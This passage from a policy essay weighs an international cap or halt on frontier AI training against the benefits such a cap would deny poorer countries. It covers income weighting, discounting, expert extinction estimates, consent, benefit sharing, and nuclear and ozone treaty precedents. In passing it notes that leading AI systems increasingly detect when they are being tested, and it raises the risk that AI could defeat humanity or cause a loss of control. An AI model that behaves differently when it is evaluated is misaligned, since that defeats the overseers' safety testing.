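Without income weights, the answer for the world is nearly the same as the answer for the rich, because they have most of the money. Weights move it towards the answer for the poor. Weighting makes the regime harder to justify in case A, where the poor lose a larger share of their income than the rich, and easier to justify in case B, where the rich lose a larger share. On the World Bank's projections, income weights favour restriction, although supporters of developing countries may expect them to favour wider access to AI.

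The table leaves out deaths, which could matter more than lost income. If AI could avert a million deaths a year among the poor group, counting them would add one percentage point to the group's break-even figure, several times what lost income adds in either case. A poor country's strongest objection to a restriction is therefore about medicine, and its force depends on the measured benefits of AI in clinics, which are still uncertain.

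Growiec and Prettner include a term for aversion to inequality in their general formula but leave it out of their calculations. Their 0.28% limit is therefore calculated as if it doesn't matter who gets the growth.

### Discounting and people not yet born

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life saved ten years from now counts as 0.74 of a life saved today, and one saved in a century as 0.05. There is a good reason to discount money, since people in the future will probably be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to them. It is much harder to explain why a death in 2126 would be less bad than one in 2026.

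The effect of discounting depends on when the harm comes. If a regime causes deaths through delay over the next ten years to prevent a catastrophe 20 years away, a 3% discount rate raises the break-even figure in the first example from 0.12 to 0.19 points, because the catastrophe is discounted more than the earlier deaths. Growiec and Prettner found that patience can make a planner more or less cautious. If AI would kill everyone later, a patient planner is more cautious. With a curvature of 1.5, the planner accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 118 years away at a discount rate of 5%, and at least 613 years away at a rate of 1%. But if the danger comes first and the wealth later, a patient planner takes bigger risks. With a curvature of 1, the highest extinction risk the planner accepts is 34% at a discount rate of 5% and 69% at a rate of 1%.

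Counting people who haven't been born yet usually strengthens the case for a temporary halt. If extinction would prevent the lives of 100 billion future people as well as kill everyone alive, the break-even figure in the first example falls from 0.12 to 0.009 points, because most of those future people would be born after the halt ended and lose nothing by it. In Jones's spending model, counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. This reasoning applies only to extinction or a permanent loss of control, because the survivors of a catastrophe that killed a billion people could still have descendants.

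Someone who cares about future generations has reason to support a long delay but oppose a permanent ban. In Jones's example, the world would last 10,000 years, with a million births a year. If AI doubles how long people live, twice as many people are alive at any time. A planner who wants the greatest total welfare and counts all generations equally would then accept a nearly 50% risk of extinction rather than never have AI.

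Governments may not be able to justify much by appealing to future generations in any case. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that an argument based on all future people would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government can't demand. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Some countries can afford that spending, but it would more easily become an extreme sacrifice in a country where a small loss of income means that a child leaves school.

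### Probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands

These calculations all depend on the probability of catastrophe, and experts' estimates of it differ widely. Growiec and Prettner collected estimates that range from less than 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Bengio's is about 20%. A group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

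The break-even formula makes this disagreement a little easier to handle, because it narrows the question to how much a regime reduces the risk. The next table shows what share of the risk a regime would have to remove to make up for a ten-year delay.

| Believed risk of catastrophe | If AI would avert 1 million deaths a year | If AI would avert 60 million deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | More than all of it | More than all of it |
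| 0.38% | 32% | More than all of it |
| 5% | 2.4% | More than all of it |
| 20% | 0.6% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.13% | 7.6% |

If a halt meant losing only the smaller gain, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more could justify even a leaky treaty. Only people who think catastrophe is quite likely could support a ten-year halt on these terms if it meant losing the larger gain.

An official who doesn't know which expert to believe can average their estimates. If she thinks LeCun and Bengio are equally likely to be right, she should act as if the risk were about 10%. The high estimate dominates this average, which seems to favour restriction, but a high estimate of the gains dominates their average in the same way. If there is a 10% chance that AI would avert 60 million deaths a year and a 90% chance that it would avert 1 million, the average is 6.9 million, and the break-even figure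 rises from 0.12 to 0.83 points.

The two unknowns are also connected because, as Jones notes, the AI most likely to raise living standards enormously is also the most likely to threaten human survival. A system that could defeat humanity could presumably do a great deal of medical research. So supporters of a halt can't simply combine a high estimate of the danger with a low estimate of the benefits, and opponents can't assume that AI will cure ageing but never be powerful enough to be dangerous.

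Supporters of a halt can partly rebut this by pointing out that superintelligence brings benefits only if it is safe, so a 20% chance of catastrophe also removes a fifth of the expected cures. If narrow medical AI could produce many of the cures during a halt, the halt would delay fewer of them. How many it could produce is an open scientific question, and the answer affects the result more than the choice of discount rate does.

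### Precaution

Some people think lost gains shouldn't be weighed against catastrophic risk because the probabilities are little more than guesses. They argue that when nobody can say how likely a disaster is, governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Scher and colleagues make a somewhat similar argument, though they do use a probability. They call accepting a 10% chance of extinction wholly inconsistent with how societies manage other dangers. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

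The comparison with nuclear power is a strong argument against accepting a 10% risk, but a weaker argument that gains can't be weighed against catastrophic risk at all. Countries build nuclear plants and accept a small chance of an accident in return for electricity.

A more basic fault of a rule that looks only at the worst outcome is that it gives the same answer whether the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in a billion. It can also fail to give any answer. Extinction could still happen under a halt, because a treaty could collapse or a pandemic that better AI would have stopped could kill everyone. If extinction is also possible without a halt, the worst outcomes are equal, and the official has to compare how likely they are.

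The American philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense only in special conditions. One was that people care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees. Precaution is therefore easiest to defend where people already live well. A comfortable person in Geneva, with good doctors and a long life ahead, may roughly meet this condition, but a mother in a district without a clinic does not, because her guaranteed minimum is the life she has now.

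A more modest kind of precaution holds up against these objections. A government can admit that it has only rough ranges for the risk and the gains, and look for a policy that does acceptably across most of them. In the last table, a treaty that removed a third of the risk would pass in almost every row of the first column and fail in most rows of the second. The debate would then at least be about whether gains on the scale of the second column are likely, and whether a halt would delay them.

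### Consent

Another objection is that nobody has the right to make this gamble for other people. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who are unusually willing to take risks, will decide whether to deploy the most powerful systems. A company in San Francisco may think a 5% chance of extinction is worth taking, but extinction would also kill a farmer in Malawi who had no say in the decision. The 2025 statement against superintelligence partly answers this objection by calling for strong public support before anyone builds it.

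The same objection applies to a halt. If AI would have saved the farmer's child, the diplomats who agreed to stop it imposed that death on her without asking. If every policy needed the agreement of everyone it might harm, it would be wrong either to build advanced AI or to forbid it, but the world has to do one or the other.

People who defend weighing gains against risk point out that societies routinely impose small risks without individual consent. Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians, and most people accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected governments set the speed limits. A frontier AI developer doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions, since the risk may be large, the benefits may go mostly to rich countries, and no government represents everyone in danger. A treaty controlled by two superpowers would have some of the same faults,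 though it would impose delay rather than a risk of extinction.

A halt falls somewhere between doing harm and allowing it, so that distinction gives its defenders limited support. A better reason to treat a halt differently from a gamble on AI is that governments can compensate many of the people who lose from a halt, whereas extinction would leave no one to give or receive compensation. Governments can pay for clinics, medicines and existing AI tools. This can't bring back a child who died while waiting, but it can prevent other deaths in the same village.

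Billions of people can't sign a contract, but one can ask what each of them would have reason to accept. In Jones's model, a person living on $2,000 a year would accept more danger than an American would if she got the same growth. In Bostrom's model, she would accept a great deal of danger if she could count on getting the cure. She would also have reason to accept a halt to AI development if it made her safer and the halt's supporters compensated her for what she lost. But she has no reason to accept the danger if she would get neither the growth nor the cure, and she may have good reason to refuse a halt if nobody would compensate her.

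## Can a regime limit the danger and still deliver the benefits?

A restrictive regime can do less harm to poor countries by forbidding less, through narrow training limits, exemptions and expiry dates. Its supporters can make up for some of what it still forbids by providing access to models, shared compute and money, but some ways of sharing AI would also spread the danger the regime is meant to contain.

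### Forbidding less

Governments could limit only the largest training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations, which would block a run like the one that produced the protein model ESM3. A cap of 10²⁶ would allow that run and nearly all university research.

The extra room under a higher cap reduces safety. If algorithms keep improving at the rate the treaty's drafters cite, each tripling of the cap would let a developer legally train a particular dangerous model a year sooner. To keep the best legal model from becoming more capable, governments would have to lower a cap of 10²⁶ to about 10²⁴ within roughly four years. A country that joined because the cap was generous might feel cheated unless the treaty set out that schedule from the start.

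Computation is also a crude measure of danger, since a large model of crop genetics may be harmless while a small model of viruses may be dangerous. Regulators could instead test models for dangerous abilities, but only after the models have been trained, and leading systems are getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

Exemptions would let chosen fields exceed the general limit. The draft treaty would allow them for medical technology, though either the United States or China could veto them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of how countries could share AI's benefits, favours narrow tools for health care, farming and public services because these raise fewer worries about misuse than general systems.

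Exempting narrow models works for software that grades photographs of retinas. It works less well for Rori, the mathematics tutor, or for the tool that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi, because both rely on general language models. An exemption wide enough to let a company train a much better model for Rori would also let it train one for everything else. In biology, even a narrow model may be as useful for designing toxins as vaccines. An exemption is therefore safer if it depends on what the model can do rather than on the purpose its developer declares.

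A laboratory in Nairobi would also need a timely answer to its application. A treaty could require automatic approval of low-risk applications unless its technical body gave reasons to refuse within, say, 90 days. That rule would suit a model that predicts maize yields, though few people would want it for a model of viruses.

An expiry date would end a regime unless its members voted to renew it. Barnett and Scher favour a long halt, but they also give a reason to want an expiry date. Under a halt, they rate the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low, but the risk of a bad "lock-in", such as lasting authoritarian rule, as medium.

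Before each vote, an independent panel could estimate the benefits people would lose during another term and the danger it would prevent. If the blocked models would avert a million deaths a year, a three-year renewal would have to cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.036 percentage points to break even. If scientific progress meant the models would avert 10 million deaths a year, the renewal would have to cut the chance by 0.36 points. A halt could therefore be worth having in 2027 but not in 2036, even if AI were equally dangerous in both years.

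The panel could count refused exemptions, months spent waiting for licences, and clinics that lost a service, but not the people who would have been saved by medicines that were never invented. The draft treaty's three-yearly conferences could take on this work.

A renewal vote would give anyone planning to cheat a date to prepare for, and it would let any government with a veto demand favours. One compromise is to set different defaults for different limits. The cap on the largest training runs could continue until members voted to loosen it, while limits on access to existing models would lapse unless members voted to keep them.

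### Sharing access, compute and money

A narrow regime can still leave a poor country with nothing it can use. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that a mere opportunity to benefit doesn't satisfy this claim. One of their examples is obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London developed in the early 1600s and hid for more than three generations to protect their business. During that time, women and babies died in births that forceps could have made safer.

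The forceps example is persuasive about inventions that are safe to share. Forceps can't cause large-scale harm, so the example doesn't settle what is owed when sharing is dangerous. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect that AI will need a mix of open publication, free services, state provision and international action, but they leave the details to others.

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit-sharing into sharing the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) and offering access through an interface both count as sharing access, but they create very different security problems.

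| What countries share | Security problem | How recipients can lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone can copy and retrain them, and nobody can recall them | No chips or engineers to run the model |
| Access through an interface | Some users will get round the safeguards | The supplier can cut them off |
| Chips or shared compute | Someone may train a dangerous model or divert the chips | Too little power, data or skilled staff |
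| Money | Little direct danger, though it can buy chips | Donors stop paying, or there is no better model to buy |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop models and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. The Collaborative could offer its safe technology to governments that agreed to join a system of AI rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post about what the United States could offer other countries, lists ways for a model's owner to control such access. The owner could provide narrow models, or general ones one to three generations old. It could also filter the model's answers, monitor its use, slow it down, or withdraw it.

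A government that can withdraw a model from other countries can use that power to threaten them. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might come to rely on a foreign model for its public services, and then lose access unless it adopted an unrelated policy. A leading country could also restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, and then offer to ease the restriction as a "benefit". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes benefit-sharing as a way to attract countries that aren't at the frontier. It also describes a proposal in which members would have to restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed certification. A country with no AI industry of its own might find it hard to refuse an agreement that combined the two.

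An interface is safer than a published model because the supplier can cut off users, so no supplier can entirely remove the risk of losing access. A treaty could limit how suppliers use that power, for example by letting them block a suspicious account immediately but requiring an independent panel's consent to block a country. Each country could also keep copies of older models that are safe enough to publish, so that a hospital that lost access to the best model would still have one that worked.

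The price of access is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that a year of ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. They also priced a million tokens of input and a million of output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at $18. At that rate, giving a billion people 1,000 tokens a day would cost about $3.3 billion a year. With a model as good as the first ChatGPT, which cost $0.07 per million tokens in late 2024, it would cost about $26 million. So donors could afford to guarantee access to somewhat older models. Most of the money would go on connections, devices and staff.

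Compute is harder to share. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported in 2024 that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters that can train large models. The body called it "unrealistic to promise access to compute" that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. Dennis and colleagues consider a shared pool of compute, like the "CERN for AI" that civil society coalitions want. They also consider subsidies for renting cloud computing, which a donor can adjust as needs change.

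A donor may also worry about where the chips go. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that providing compute to poorer countries could reduce inequality, but that policymakers might reasonably prefer to keep it in countries with strong state capacity, to prevent misuse or diversion. Cloud providers could check that customers aren't training high-risk models, and future chips might block such training themselves. But then a foreign company or government would be monitoring the country's researchers, which is part of what many developing countries want to escape.

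The draft treaty would let anyone own 16 H100 chips without monitoring, which leaves room for a modest alternative. At 2025 prices, donors could give a set of 16 to each of the 118 countries absent from the main AI initiatives for about $59 million, plus the cost of power, cooling and staff. One set could run many open-weight models and adapt small ones to local languages. It could also retrain the protein model AlphaFold 2 in about two days.

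Even this carries some risk, because someone could link all 118 sets and train a model at the treaty's cap in about six days instead of two years, although ordinary internet connections would make this much slower. Inspectors would have to watch for links between clusters as well as for large clusters.

Sharing money does not directly spread dangerous knowledge, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Under the *Windfall Clause*, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. A company might agree because it would pay nothing unless it became enormously rich. OpenAI had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and reserved the rest for its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

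Profit-sharing fits badly with a halt, because a halt would probably prevent the windfall profits that were to be shared. Poor countries would give up better models in return for a share of profits that companies might never make. A fixed annual contribution from governments would suit a restrictive regime better, but governments have a poor record on foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target of 0.7% of national income.

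Promises of every kind also have to hold when governments change. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests binding treaties, small reversible steps, and money or other assets that a country forfeits if it breaks its word. It also warns that these measures may fail if one country's AI makes that country powerful enough to break promises with little consequence. An effective halt would help, because no country would gain that kind of lead.

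### What donors have promised

The UN advisory body wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide". *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, described what that floor might consist of in each country: basic skills, computing power, data and models, a national strategy, and links with other countries. A Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend it over two to four years, mainly in countries where AI has barely begun to spread.

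In a February 2026 speech published by the United Nations, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The largest cloud and technology companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026, or more than $3 billion every day and a half. Spread over four years and the roughly 1.2 billion people in the least developed countries, the $3 billion comes to about 60 cents per person a year. That could pay for a national computing centre and some training, but not for connecting every clinic.

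The fund seems to have made little progress since. In July 2026, the Group of 77 and China was still asking governments to put the voluntary financing options into operation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes calls at the Geneva dialogue for more investment in computing power, data and skills, but mentions no contributions. By early December, there was no clear public sign that anyone had paid into the fund. The dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027.

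Guterres's report proposed several ways to raise the money, including voluntary donations from technology platforms of between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower. The report compared this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. However, governments require passengers to pay that charge, while platforms could choose not to donate.

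Others have promised larger sums outside the UN. An AI summit for Africa resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund, but the United Nations warned that several such announcements had no clear source of money. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from any recent initiative. AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026) reports that the foundation pledged $1 billion in September to improve access to AI. This is a third of the UN's target, but the foundation will spend it outside the UN fund.

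None of this money compensates for a restriction, and donors can stop giving it whenever they like. A treaty could make payments compulsory, but the United States, the country best able to pay, is hostile to global AI rules. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

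### The nuclear bargain

Governments have tried before to trade a restriction for access to a technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up nuclear weapons, and Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas.

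Developing countries did get some benefits through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps about 150 countries and territories use nuclear science, mostly in medicine, farming and safety. With its help, Zanzibar eliminated the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle and people, by releasing males sterilized with radiation. But the agency's main fund for this work relies on voluntary contributions, and its target in the early 2020s was about €90 million a year, or roughly €600,000 per recipient.

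Nuclear power spread much less. Africa's only operating nuclear power station is in South Africa, which started it in 1984, seven years before joining the treaty. This is largely because few poor countries could afford a reactor or had a grid big enough for one. Article V also promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, but no country ever received one.

Suppliers later tightened the terms. In 1974, India, which wasn't a member of the treaty, exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. In 2011, the group added stricter conditions for selling equipment that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium, since either process can produce material for bombs.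 But in 2008 it had already exempted India, letting it buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty. Countries that had kept to the treaty could fairly complain that India got much of its benefit without accepting its restrictions.

Dennis and colleagues observe that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made the world safer but left lasting inequalities between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Its Article IV set no amount or timetable for assistance and named no independent judge of whether suppliers had done enough. AI proposals risk repeating this. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have its members work "in good-faith" towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, but its article on benefits names no amount.

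AI differs from nuclear power in several ways that weaken the comparison. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. Most power stations use fuel enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so a country can have the fuel without having a bomb. A general AI model has no such gap between its civilian and dangerous forms, and anyone who gets its weights can copy them at almost no cost. That makes a broad right to "the fullest possible exchange" more dangerous for AI than it was for nuclear power.

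But AI's benefits are much easier to deliver than a reactor. A phone company can offer an AI farming adviser to a million people without building anything that costs billions of dollars. The nuclear treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, whereas a cap on training would bind the leading AI countries too, even if they kept their existing models.

### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. It restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply. Even so, China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for the change.

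The resulting Multilateral Fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which they did. Richer countries had paid in more than $4 billion by 2020 and agreed on another $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The money covers the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a factory that makes refrigerators.

The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with small exceptions. Global use of the chemicals it set out to eliminate has now fallen by nearly 99%. If countries keep to the protocol, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

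The protocol also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on finance and technology from richer ones. A country that received too little could notify the other members, and while they considered its case, they could not start proceedings against it for breaking the rules. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. The draft AI treaty would instead begin with an Executive Council of two superpowers.

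An AI regime couldn't copy all of the Montreal Protocol. Ozone loss is gradual, so the world could tolerate ten more years of CFCs from poor countries. Someone who thinks one training run could cause extinction can't allow any country a ten-year grace period for such runs. Poor countries could safely have extra time for lesser duties, such as registering small clusters or setting up an inspection agency. If donors didn't pay, those duties could lapse while the cap stayed in force.

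Factories could also replace CFCs with other chemicals, so families still got refrigerators, and the companies that sold the substitutes had a reason to support the protocol. There is not yet a substitute for an AI model that nobody has trained. An accountant can calculate the cost of a new production line, but nobody can work out the compensation owed for a malaria drug that was never discovered.

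Cheating is also easier to detect with CFCs than with AI. In 2018, scientists reported, based on air samples, that someone was producing a banned CFC again. Later research traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A hidden AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, although a large one needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

### The same cap with and without a guarantee

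Suppose governments sign a treaty banning the largest training runs for ten years. In one version, existing models remain legal and the treaty does nothing else. In the other, richer countries also pay $3 billion a year to guarantee that a billion people in the poorest countries can use those models. The money covers connections, equipment, staff and access to the models, including local copies of those that are safe to copy. It adds to existing aid, and donors would not have given it without the treaty.

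All the figures here are illustrative. Assume that the banned models would have averted 300,000 deaths a year in these countries, and that the guarantee averts one death per $15,000 spent, or 200,000 a year.

| Over ten years, in the poorest countries | Cap alone | Cap with a funded guarantee | Donors stop after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths because better models don't arrive | 3 million | 3 million | 3 million |
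| Deaths averted by the guarantee | None | 2 million | 600,000 |
| Net deaths | 3 million | 1 million | 2.4 million |
| Break-even risk reduction for these countries | 0.30 points | 0.10 points | 0.24 points |

If the cap lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.2 percentage points, these countries are worse off with the cap alone but better off with the cap and the guarantee together. The guarantee makes that difference only if it averts at least a million deaths in ten years, which means spending no more than $30,000 per death averted. It would easily do that if it brought proven tools to clinics that could treat the patients they diagnosed. It might fail if most of the money paid for chatbots in clinics with no medicines.

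At $3 billion a year, donors would have to pay for at least five years before these countries came out ahead, so a poor country would be wise to ask for much of the money early. The UN's 2025 report describes a vaccine program that worked this way. Governments made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine alliance Gavi could spend the proceeds immediately. If richer countries did the same for AI, a later government that lost interest would still owe the bondholders, and the clinics would already have their equipment.

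The guarantee could make the cap more effective if it persuaded countries that might otherwise host a forbidden data centre to join. It could also make the world more dangerous if it gave more people access to harmful abilities. Raising the probability of extinction by just 0.024 percentage points would cancel out the 2 million lives that the guarantee saves. Sharing software that reads X-rays or forecasts the monsoon should add far less risk than that, but sharing the weights of a model that could help someone design a pathogen might add more.
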